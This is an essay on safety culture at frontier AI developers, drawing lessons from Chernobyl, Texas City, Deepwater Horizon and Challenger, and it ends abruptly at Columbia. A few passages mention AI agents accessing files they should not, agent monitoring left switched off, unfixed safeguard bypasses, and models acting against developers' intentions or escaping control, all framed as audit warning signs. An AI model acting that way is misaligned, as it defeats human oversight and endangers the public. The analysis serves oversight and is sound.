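# Safety culture inside frontier AI developers and how to assess it

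## What safety culture means and how it applies to AI developers

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities, habits and assumptions that determine how an organization treats danger when safety conflicts with speed, money or convenience. The idea began in the nuclear industry and later spread to aviation, rail, oil, chemicals and medicine. It now comes up in discussions of frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

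Written rules never cover everything. A company's safety culture is, roughly, what people there tend to do in situations the rules don't cover, and their reasons for doing it. In one hypothetical case, a researcher at a frontier AI developer is running the last tests on a new model two days before its launch. One test checks whether the model will help with a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The previous model refused all fifty times, but the new one helps six times out of fifty. The researcher isn't sure the test is sound, because she changed the wording of some questions last week and that alone might explain the difference. She could tell her manager, rerun the test quietly, or assume that another team has already looked. Her manager could hold the launch or explain the result away.

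### From Chernobyl to the nine traits

The term "safety culture" dates from the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which its expert panel, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), wrote after the meeting in Vienna. INSAG recommended that plants back up properly reviewed procedures with a "nuclear safety culture" and, where necessary, with discipline, but it did not define the phrase. It put much of the blame for the accident on operators who broke rules, then revised that account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), after more information had emerged about the reactor's design and about poor communication among designers, operators and regulators.

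INSAG then defined the term in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). An organization has a safety culture when its characteristics and its people's attitudes ensure that safety issues get the attention their importance calls for, ahead of anything else. INSAG included both the framework that managers set up and how staff respond to it, and held that following good practices mechanically isn't enough. Since attitudes can't be observed directly, assessors have to look for their visible effects.

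INSAG expected everyone in the industry to read this and answer, "But this is what we do already", so it appended well over a hundred questions, meant to make people think rather than serve as a yes-or-no checklist. Some apply to an AI company almost unchanged. INSAG asks research organizations whether staff have a way to report new information that might overturn an earlier safety analysis, where they can appeal if the first person they tell does nothing, and how often anyone uses these routes. It also asks whether managers, when safety delays the start of a plant, use the delay to show staff that safety comes first. The same question fits the researcher's situation, with a launch in place of a plant's start.

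Twenty years later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants and materials, published its own definition. The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behavior that result when leaders and staff together commit to putting safety ahead of competing goals. It also lists nine traits, which are patterns of thinking, feeling and behaving that emphasize safety, especially when production, schedule or cost conflicts with it.

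| Trait | What the NRC expects, in paraphrase | What it would mean for the researcher's result |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | Leaders show their commitment in what they decide and do | The chief executive accepts a late launch |
| Problem identification and resolution | People find, assess and fix safety problems promptly | Someone works out why the model helped six times |
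| Personal accountability | Everyone takes responsibility for safety | She doesn't assume that another team has seen it |
| Work processes | People plan and control work so that it stays safe | The schedule leaves room for a bad result |
| Continuous learning | People look for ways to learn about safety and use them | Afterwards, someone asks why the test ran so late |
| Environment for raising concerns | Staff can speak up without fear of retaliation | She doesn't fear for her job or her bonus |
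| Effective safety communication | Communication keeps its focus on safety | The result reaches whoever approves the launch, caveats included |
| Respectful work environment | Trust and respect run through the organization | Colleagues can doubt the test without belittling her |
| Questioning attitude | People resist complacency and keep challenging existing conditions | Someone asks what follows if the result is real |

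Panelists from across the regulated industries and members of the public agreed on the first eight traits at a workshop in February 2010. NRC staff later added the ninth to address complacency. The policy statement is not binding, and the NRC noted that it had not developed the traits for inspections. The agency covered both safety and security in one statement because it had seen security lapses with the same causes as safety problems, including guards who slept on shift in the "ready room" of a nuclear plant. AI companies also have reason to cover both, since someone might steal a model.

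RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, notes in *What is safety culture?* that no universal definition exists, and lists several short ones, including "The way we do things around here". That one is easy to remember, but it could describe any company, because every company has a way of doing things. Unlike both nuclear definitions, it doesn't rank safety above competing goals such as meeting a schedule.

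### Visible signs, stated values and hidden assumptions

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010), Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist at MIT, gave the best-known account of how much of a culture an outsider can see. He separated three levels, from most to least visible. Artifacts are the things anyone can see, such as offices, documents, and behavior. Espoused values are the principles people state and the reasons they give. Basic assumptions are what members take so much for granted that they rarely put it into words.

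At the researcher's company, the launch checklist and the form for reporting concerns are artifacts. The website's statement that safety comes first is an espoused value. The basic assumption might be that launch dates don't change, which nobody wrote down but new employees learned by noticing who got into trouble.

An organization's enacted values are the priorities its decisions reveal, as distinct from the values it espouses. The two can match for years without an observer learning much, because most decisions don't force a choice between safety and other goals. Postponing a launch for safety reasons is stronger evidence of a company's priorities when a rival is releasing a model that same week than when nobody was waiting for the launch.

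Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, recommended getting at the bottom level by interviewing people in groups, because culture belongs to a group. He also described three questions that a consultant colleague asks front-line workers: what the important rules are, whether it is ever all right to break one, and why it was all right that time. The third answer is the useful one. For instance, workers in New York manholes went without their safety glasses on hot days because the lenses steamed up and they couldn't see. An interviewer at an AI company could ask when it is acceptable to launch before a test has finished, and then ask why.

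Safety climate, as distinct from safety culture, is what employees say they perceive about safety at a given time, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Schein placed climate at the surface of culture, with the artifacts, and complained that most surveys presented as measures of culture capture only selected parts of it, mainly how employees feel about their organization. If a researcher sincerely agrees in a survey that she feels free to raise concerns, her answer is weak evidence of what she will do when the whole company is waiting for a launch. Questionnaires are still useful because they are cheap, repeatable, and can reveal a sharp fall in one team's scores.

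Schein doubted the phrase "safety culture" because groups have cultures, while safety is a goal. He thought one could properly speak only of a group's assumptions about safety. He also saw at least three subcultures in every organization: executives, who watch the finances; engineers, who want to design out human error; and operators, who deal with problems as they arise. Each makes its own assumptions about danger, and he doubted that a whole organization could be said to share one set. An AI company is also divided among people who train models, people who sell them and people who test them for danger. If Schein was right, a single safety-culture score for a company averages over groups that may disagree sharply.

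### Whether the warning gets through

Two other models deal with what happens to the warning itself. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, divided safety culture into components in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The aim is an informed culture, in which the people who run a system know what state it is in. At the researcher's company, that means whoever approves the launch knows about the six answers. This requires a reporting culture, in which she passes the result on even if the fault turns out to be hers. She is likelier to do so in a just culture, where the company protects people who admit honest errors, such as running the test a week later than she should have, but still disciplines reckless conduct, such as faking a result. INSAG had asked for much the same balance in 1991, with discipline for gross negligence but never in a way that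 teaches people to hide mistakes. In a flexible culture, authority can shift to whoever has the relevant knowledge, so for two days a junior specialist's view of the test might outweigh a vice president's. In a learning culture, the company then draws the right conclusion and acts on it, perhaps by moving the test to an earlier stage.

Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, classified organizations by how they handle information, especially bad news. Suppose a researcher reports a worrying test result shortly before a model's launch. In a pathological organization, where people treat information as a means to power and punish whoever brings trouble, her manager asks who authorized the test. In a bureaucratic organization, where people keep to their departments and procedures, she fills in a form, and a committee considers it five days after the model's release. In a generative organization,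 where people care most about the task, a colleague thanks her and calls two others who know the test, and the launch is delayed until they understand the result. The bureaucratic type is probably the hardest to identify from outside because its paperwork is in order. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors of AI companies check whether staff actively look for hidden weaknesses before these cause an incident, not just whether safety policies exist.

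*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, distinguishes permission to raise a concern from power over the outcome. Culture can make it legitimate for a junior person to object, but whether the objection stops anything depends on who holds authority and whether the organization agreed beforehand to treat such an objection as decisive instead of debating it each time. The paper also warns managers against thinking of culture as something they can install, like an operating system.

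### What a frontier AI developer does

A developer first trains a model on enormous amounts of text and other data, using thousands of specialized chips, and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The result is a very large file of numbers called the model's weights. Staff test the model and usually start using it themselves, for instance to write code and run experiments. Finally, the developer releases the model through an app, through a paid connection for other companies' software, or as weights that anyone can download.

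Some of the dangers of an AI model arise before its release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, covers malicious use, meaning fake content, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covers malfunction, which ranges from unreliable or biased output to models that people can no longer control. Theft is another danger, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and a model that acts against its developers' intentions could do damage on the company's own computers. A safety test just before release is therefore already late if staff have been using the model for a month.

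Most of the large developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Typically the company sets a threshold, such as a model that gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and commits to measures if a model reaches it, such as tighter security, limits on release and sometimes a halt. With a good framework, the researcher would know whether six answers out of fifty cross the threshold, and who decides if that is unclear. On paper, such a framework is the advance agreement that Kroll and colleagues ask for.

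These frameworks contain little about culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the frameworks of 12 developers, and eight scored 10% or lower on its risk culture criterion. Modest commitments were enough for a higher score. Anthropic got 50% for mandatory periodic training in information security, and xAI got 50% for stating that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. These scores rate only the documents, and a company's actual habits may be better or worse than its framework suggests.

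### Where AI differs from a reactor or a refinery

Nuclear engineers argue about how likely a meltdown is, but they agree that it can happen and that it would be terrible. People who work on AI lack that common ground. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty because some experts think that loss of control over AI could end in human extinction, though they acknowledge that others dispute how likely or how near this is. Kroll and colleagues, who take safety just as seriously, reject questions about hypothetical future systems and want to focus on harm from systems already in use, such as an algorithm that underestimated Black patients' need for care. Two people at the same developer could hold these different views and so interpret the researcher's result differently.

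The people at risk differ too. A reactor or refinery endangers its own workers first, and managers know them. Schein mentions an executive who began to take safety programs seriously when he could no longer face telling yet another family that an employee had died on the job. An AI researcher who lets a bad result pass will most likely go home unharmed, and if someone misuses the model, the victims may be strangers in another country. (A model that escaped all human control would be an exception, since its developers would be in danger along with everyone else.)

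AI developers also lack an agreed definition of safe operation. A reactor has limits for power, pressure and temperature, and instruments that show when it nears them. For AI models, Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in how testers word a prompt can shift results considerably, and the British government's AI safety institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. In January 2023, engineers, AI researchers and lawyers at the workshop behind CASMI's *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* were still trying to work out what prevented the field from defining "safe". Frameworks with thresholds have appeared since, but each company writes its own, so there is no shared standard for, say, how many harmful answers out of fifty are acceptable. AI developers therefore rely more on staff judgment than reactor operators do, and culture shapes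 that judgment.

Kroll and colleagues would disagree with part of this. They argue that AI is not exceptional and that technology companies already practice a discipline much like safety engineering. In site reliability engineering, which keeps large online services running, leaders agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. When a service has used up that "error budget", the team delays new features. Leaders can overrule the limit, but the culture deliberately makes this difficult. This shows that software companies can learn to accept delays. But an outage is visible within minutes and costs the company money, whereas the researcher's problem concerns a rare harm, perhaps years away, to people who aren't customers. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they expect pressure will have to come from outside, for instance through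 regulation.

### Why audits can turn into box-ticking

Outside pressure usually means rules and audits, and David Manheim, who studies AI risk and policy, argues in the preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) that their value depends on culture. People who don't care about safety dodge a regulation or satisfy only its letter, he argues, as carmakers did when they cheated on emissions tests, while the same audits and standards help people who do care to do better. *Auditing of AI* (2024) uses the long history of workplace inspection to support the first point. It states that the main purpose of a safety audit is to assess and improve safety culture, but that audits can decay into a routine that wastes money and gives false reassurance. The company whose researcher ran the test could easily pass such an audit, because the log contains her result and a manager signed the form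 before the model was released on schedule.

Manheim expects a safety culture to be hard to build in AI, partly because people disagree about the risks and pay most attention to dangers that they meet regularly or that could hurt them. He adds that industries with strong safety cultures maintain them through routines, such as pilots' checklists and plant operators' emergency drills. Those routines address hazards that exist today, and few of the feared AI risks can be handled with a checklist. AI companies also took their habits from academia and start-ups, which seldom focus on danger. Academic researchers value openness and rarely have to consider harm from their work, while start-up founders value speed. Such habits are difficult to change once established. He also thinks AI companies do not put safety ahead of profit the way airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals do, and do not hire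 people who care about safety culture.

That last comparison overstates the older industries' record. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of Boeing, whose culture produced unsafe designs even though its industry is famous for its attention to safety. An industry's good reputation evidently doesn't mean that every company in it is safe, so assessors need to look at each AI developer individually.

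The argument is also partly circular, because audits work best once people care, yet Manheim counts audits among the ways to get them to care. An audit of a careless company can at least make its carelessness common knowledge, which partly resolves the problem. To replace the missing routines, Manheim suggests formal analysis of future risks and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. Kroll and colleagues recommend a similar exercise, the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the likely causes. They warn that the premortem itself becomes a hazard if people come to believe it has solved safety.

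## What investigators found at Chernobyl, Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

Much of what people know about safety culture comes from accident investigations. After a disaster, investigators can read an organization's maintenance records and emails and question its staff at length, which outsiders can rarely do otherwise. Three of the most studied cases are the explosions at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986, at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. Shortly before each explosion, the people in charge had figures that looked good.

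### Chernobyl and its two explanations

The Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether, if the plant lost outside power, a turbine that was still spinning down could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The plant should have settled this before Unit 4 went into operation in December 1983, so the test was more than two years overdue.

On the afternoon of 25 April 1986, with the reactor at half power, staff disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. Then the controller of the Kiev power grid asked for a delay, and the reactor ran for another nine hours with the system off. After midnight, its power dropped almost to zero. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of heat, but the operators could raise it only to 200, and even that required pulling out nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons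 and slow the reaction. They went ahead with the test anyway, cutting the steam to the turbine at 1:23:04, and pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds later. Within seconds the power surged and the reactor exploded.

Soviet experts gave the first official explanation in Vienna that August. Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues (1986), in *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences*, called the prime cause an "extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff. They listed six violations and wrote that the staff mainly wanted to finish the test quickly and had "lost any feeling for the hazards involved". INSAG found this plausible and, in its 1986 report for the IAEA, called errors and violations the major factors. Western nuclear experts largely agreed. According to a later account in Nuclear Engineering International, they were also trying to convince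 a worried public that nothing similar could happen in their own countries.

By 1992, several of the actions reported as violations had turned out not to break any rules. In its revised report for the IAEA, INSAG acknowledged that no rule had prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts, and that the chief engineer had approved disconnecting the emergency cooling. Plant procedures required staff to disable one of the automatic shutdowns at low power. INSAG had written in 1986 that this shutdown would have saved the reactor, but now thought the shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner.

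The Chernobyl operators broke the rule on how many control rods had to stay in the core. They thought the rule's purpose was to keep the power evenly spread, and apparently didn't know that a safe shutdown depended on it. The computer that worked out that number stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

The rods had a dangerous flaw. Each had a length of graphite below its absorbing part. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there sped up before it slowed down. With nearly all the rods out, pressing the shutdown button could briefly increase the reactor's power. INSAG thought this effect was probably decisive, though it doubted anyone would ever know for certain.

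Engineers had discovered the flaw in late 1983, during the start-up of the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. They also found it during the start-up of Chernobyl's Unit 4, according to a Soviet commission whose 1991 report the IAEA published with INSAG's revision. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised changes to the rods, but never made them. People apparently assumed that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur.

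Earlier accidents included a 1975 release of radioactivity from a reactor of the same type near Leningrad. A ministry commission saw that the design was at fault, and by 1976 experts were recommending work on a faster shutdown system. But the official explanation was a manufacturing defect, and the operators at Chernobyl never learned the real causes. Within six weeks of the 1986 disaster, the authorities announced the main technical remedies. The Soviet commission took that speed as evidence that the designers had understood the problems all along.

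INSAG concluded that the Chernobyl accident resulted from a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organizations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants. Until 1984, the nuclear safety regulator was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. INSAG also faulted the operators, especially for changing the test on the spot when the reactor wouldn't reach the planned power. It also criticized the hours the reactor ran without emergency cooling, which it believed had no effect on the accident but showed what people at the plant considered normal.

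According to the IAEA's 1986 report, Chernobyl's Unit 4 had been the most successful reactor of its type before the accident. Reactors of that type had run for more than 100 reactor-years in total, but that record was too short to show that they were safe. Even if all 100 years had passed without any trouble, the true rate could still have been one disaster every 33 reactor-years, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no disasters in 100 reactor-years. With 15 of these reactors, the Soviet Union would then have had a disaster roughly every two years.

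### Texas City and the wrong safety figure

The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published the main official account, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, in 2007.

That morning, workers were restarting a unit that makes petrol components. For about three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out, contrary to the written procedure. The tower should have held only a few feet of liquid. Its level gauge could not register anything above roughly ten feet, and because it was wrongly calibrated, it showed the level slowly falling while the tower filled. A separate high-level alarm never sounded. Supervisors had allowed the start-up although staff had already reported that the gauge was faulty.

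In the early afternoon the liquid overflowed the top of the tower into a pipe, and the pressure forced open the relief valves. The valves led to a drum with a tall stack open to the air, a design from the 1950s. A modern system would have sent the release to a flare, which burns it off. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, and a diesel truck with its engine running probably ignited it.

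The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005) found that all the dead were in or around trailers used as temporary offices, which stood as close as 121 feet to the release. Most of the people in the trailers were contractors who had nothing to do with the start-up, and nobody had warned them about it. Moving the trailers would have cost very little and saved lives, even if nobody had predicted which gauge would fail.

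The refinery had plenty of warnings. Eight serious incidents, two of them fires, had occurred at the same drum between 1994 and 2004, and operators had often let the level in the tower run too high during earlier start-ups without anyone investigating. BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% in 1999, soon after it took over the site, and asked for another 25% in 2004. Maintenance and training were among the things that suffered, though one can't show that a particular cut broke a particular gauge. The agency found "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of BP (*CSB*, EHS Today, 2007), and its officials spoke of a "broken safety culture" at the news conference (Dittrick, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, 2007).

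BP also commissioned an outside review of all five of its US refineries, led by former US secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, focused on process safety, which means preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions and toxic releases. Personal safety concerns everyday worker injuries, such as falls and burns. The panel's central finding, quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, was that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

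The improvement was real, which made the mistake easy to make. In 2004 the refinery's recordable injury rate was the lowest in its history, although three workers died there that year. But managers can reduce falls and cuts with gloves, handrails and reminders, none of which keeps a tower from overfilling. Injuries are also frequent enough to produce a new figure every month, while a refinery may go decades between large explosions, so a manager who wants a number for the monthly report will naturally choose the injury rate.

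The federal workplace safety agency made a similar mistake. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and investigators found that it had neglected to enforce its process safety rules at refineries like this one, according to EHS Today.

Better measures were available. According to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*, consultants working for the panel found overdue equipment tests, dangerously thin pipes that people had ignored and a failure to learn from near misses. Managers could have counted all of these before the explosion.

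### Deepwater Horizon and the test that failed

On 20 April 2010, gas and oil burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers. The crew had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to seal it and was about to leave it for another rig to use later.

The Deepwater Horizon crew checked the cement with a negative pressure test, which involves lowering the pressure inside the well. The pressure stays low if the seal is good and rises again if oil and gas leak in. It rose each time the crew released it, and finally stood at about 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe. A second, smaller pipe showed no flow. One crew member explained the difference by a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up was supposedly pressing on the drill pipe. The others accepted this, relied on the smaller pipe and called the test a success.

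No such effect could have explained the reading. The National Academies concluded that the decision to carry on despite several failed tests set off the accident. Neither the government nor the industry had a standard procedure for the test, so the crew had no agreed figure that counted as failure. A BP engineer who understood such tests was visiting the rig that day, but nobody asked him about the results, according to Claims Journal (2011). The presidential commission on the spill thought the blowout might not have happened if anyone had consulted him or an engineer on shore.

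Other managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were visiting, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The record was genuine, but the visitors could learn nothing from it about the cement. Three years earlier, the Baker Panel had publicly warned BP, at length, about reading too much into injury figures.

BP was in charge of the well, Halliburton supplied the cement, and Transocean's crew did the drilling (Moritis, 2011, *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*). With the work divided this way, each company could assume that another had checked. The commission found that Halliburton designed a flawed cement mix without enough engineering review and that BP did not supervise the design properly (University of Alaska Anchorage, 2011, *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo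 blowout cause*). Transocean had narrowly escaped a similar blowout in the North Sea four months earlier, but the lessons never reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon. The operators at Chernobyl also did not know about the accident near Leningrad.

Several of the choices that increased the risk also saved time. BP used 6 devices to centre the steel pipe in the well, although Halliburton's calculations called for 21, because it didn't want to wait for more of the right type. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling took the title of its chapter on the causes, *But, who cares, it's done, end of story*, from a BP engineer's email about that decision. BP also sent home a team that could have examined the cement with instruments.

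The commission found that many of the risky decisions clearly saved the companies time and money, whether or not anyone intended that, and that nobody had a reliable way to add up the risks as one shortcut followed another. It didn't claim that anyone had deliberately traded lives for money. It traced the blowout to a failure of management at all three companies, which seems fair to the crew members who misread a test that nobody had properly defined for them.

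### Signs that an AI developer could look for

Overdue fixes are probably the most useful sign, because they leave dated records. At an AI company, an assessor could check how long each known way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards has gone unfixed, and who agreed to leave it unfixed. Every software company has a long list of unrepaired flaws, so having one doesn't by itself show a poor safety culture. It is more worrying if someone judged the flaw serious, promised a repair and then didn't follow through, as the chief design engineer did with the control rods at Chernobyl.

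Repeated minor incidents matter for a similar reason. If a company's AI agents have four times in a year accessed files they shouldn't have, and staff closed each case separately, the fifth may be more serious. NASA had seen damaged seals on several shuttle flights before it lost Challenger.

Assessors can also count bypassed safeguards. Operators at Chernobyl could disable some protection systems with a piece of wire, sometimes legitimately. An engineer at an AI company may have a good reason to switch off the monitoring of an agent for an hour. If the monitoring is still off nine hours later because the job ran late, that is better evidence of the company's habits than the original permission. Cuts to testing are harder to judge, since a shorter test can also be a better one. The assessor would want to know whether the testers or the people responsible for the launch date asked for the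 cut.

One AI counterpart to the misleading injury rate is the number of harmful requests that a developer's filters block. If that number rises from one million to two million in a year, the filters may have improved, or twice as many people may have tried. Most of the blocked requests will be crude, and the figure leaves out whatever got through. It also doesn't measure whether a thief could copy the model or whether the model might act against its developers' intentions. Reducing everyday misuse is worthwhile, as reducing falls at a refinery is, but the company needs separate measures for the rare disasters, such as the share of expert attacks that succeed or the number of dangerous-capability tests that were unfinished at launch.

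### What hindsight does to the evidence

Investigators start out knowing the outcome. They know which gauge and which memo mattered, and can easily forget that the people involved had dozens of others to deal with. They also depend on what others are willing to tell them. INSAG admitted that its 1986 report would have been different if the Soviet experts had revealed the features of the control rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison over the accident, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG still misunderstood how the cooling water had behaved when it revised the report. He had an obvious interest in the matter, as did the designers who blamed his staff.

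A larger problem is that investigators rarely study comparable organizations that had no accident. If most refineries have overdue repairs and tight budgets, finding both at Texas City doesn't explain why that one exploded. The few existing comparisons suggest that a bad culture doesn't always lead to disaster. A Soviet psychological laboratory studied the staff at Chernobyl and found them much like the staff at other nuclear plants, "no better, but no worse" in the words of the report the IAEA published. The Baker Panel found that people tolerated serious departures from safe practice at all five of BP's US refineries, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's US Refineries*, but four of these had no explosion like the one in Texas City.

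Culture may still have made a disaster much more likely across the Soviet nuclear industry or across BP, with the location determined by chance. That is the most plausible reading, but these investigations can't show how much culture raised the risk. The panel didn't review BP's competitors. According to the University of Alaska Anchorage, one of the commission's chairmen concluded after Deepwater Horizon that the whole offshore industry had a problem, since Transocean and Halliburton worked almost everywhere. This inference was reasonable, but inspections of other rigs would have been stronger evidence.

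Evidence from before an accident is less exposed to hindsight, because the people who recorded it did not know what would follow. It includes the 1983 warning about the control rods, the reports of faulty instruments at Texas City, and the surveys that refinery and rig staff completed before the explosions. But investigators selected this evidence afterwards, and nobody has counted how many equally worrying reports at other plants were not followed by an accident.

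## How organizations come to accept rising risk

NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol knew for more than four years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records and, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), blamed the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to see a departure from safety rules as normal because nothing bad has yet happened. Most of the people she wrote about followed NASA's procedures and believed that the shuttle was safe to fly.

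### The seals, flight by flight

Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and a layer of putty was meant to keep the burning gas away from them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in June 1986 that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected the gas to touch the rings. Any damage to the rings was therefore unacceptable by the original standard.

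In a 1977 pressure test, the joints opened slightly, although Thiokol had calculated that they would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, objected in writing, and in January 1979 they called Thiokol's view of the design "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply. By the end of 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once a joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. NASA then waived its own requirement for a backup a week before the next launch. Many people in the programme continued to assume that the backup ring would hold.

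| Flight | What inspectors found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into one primary ring | Left it out of the review before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Gas had eroded two primary rings | Calculated a worst case and accepted some erosion on the next flight |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
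| 51-B, April 1985 | One primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; its backup lost 0.032 | Restricted further launches, then waived the restriction each time |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Gas had passed the primary rings in two joints between segments | Did not mention it at the top-level review for the next flight |

The important change came in early 1984, when the limit on ring damage moved from none to almost a tenth of an inch. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, a margin of about 5%. When the next damaged ring came back, engineers compared it with the new limit and found it acceptable. Later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, which made the margin look wider although nobody had changed the joint. Vaughan said in Retro Report's *Lessons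 from the Challenger Tragedy* that "they continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk."

The damage in April 1985 should have ended this reasoning, since 0.171 inches was almost twice the supposed maximum. Thiokol concluded that the ring had never been able to seal and that the leak test had been too weak to reveal this. The remedy was to test for leaks at a higher pressure. Witnesses from both organizations told the commission they knew that higher test pressures blew holes in the putty, through which gas could reach the rings. As NASA raised the pressure, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the calculation was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the other joints too.

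Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint that July, which meant someone had to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and the officials above him who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol recommended closing this one while its engineers were still looking for a repair. When the commission asked the manager who proposed this why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff recorded the problem as closed five days before the launch, which Mulloy later called an error.

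In *NASA Cultures* (2006), Vaughan explained why all this seemed reasonable at the time. The warnings were mixed, because clean flights followed damaged ones. Some seemed weak because they arose in unusual conditions that nobody expected to recur, such as the record cold in Florida before the January 1985 launch. In time, the warnings became routine. Eight of the nine flights in 1985 came back with signs of gas or heat at the seals, and damage that frequent looked like part of how the boosters worked. NASA halted flights for problems it recognized as deadly, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it lacked the time and money to investigate every ambiguous problem thoroughly.

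The physicist Richard Feynman, who also sat on the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each survival makes the next attempt seem safer. As with the Soviet reactors before Chernobyl, the safe record was too short to prove much. Even if one flight in nine were fatal, there would still be about a 6% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

### The night before the launch

Overnight temperatures before Challenger's launch were forecast to fall into the twenties Fahrenheit. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been 53 degrees, and Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had seen jet-black soot behind them after that flight. On the evening of 27 January, 34 people in three places discussed the cold by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53 degrees. A senior Marshall engineer said he was appalled by the recommendation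 but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. The most senior Thiokol manager present told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and four managers approved the launch without polling the engineers.

Normally a contractor had to show that a flight was safe, but that evening the burden of proof was reversed. Lund later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". No shuttle had flown with seals that cold, so nobody could prove that they would fail or that they would hold. Whichever side had to prove its case was going to lose, so the reversal largely decided whether the launch would go ahead.

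Thiokol and NASA had better evidence than they used. They compared the temperatures of flights that had damaged seals and saw no pattern, but they left out the undamaged flights. When the commission included all the flights, it found heat damage on 3 of the 20 at 66 degrees or above and on all four at 63 or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would be under 1%. The commission chose this temperature cutoff after the accident, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, but the data were available the night before the launch.

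### The same mistake with a different part

NASA reorganized its management and safety offices after Challenger. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The damage let in hot gas on the way back to Earth, and seven more astronauts died.

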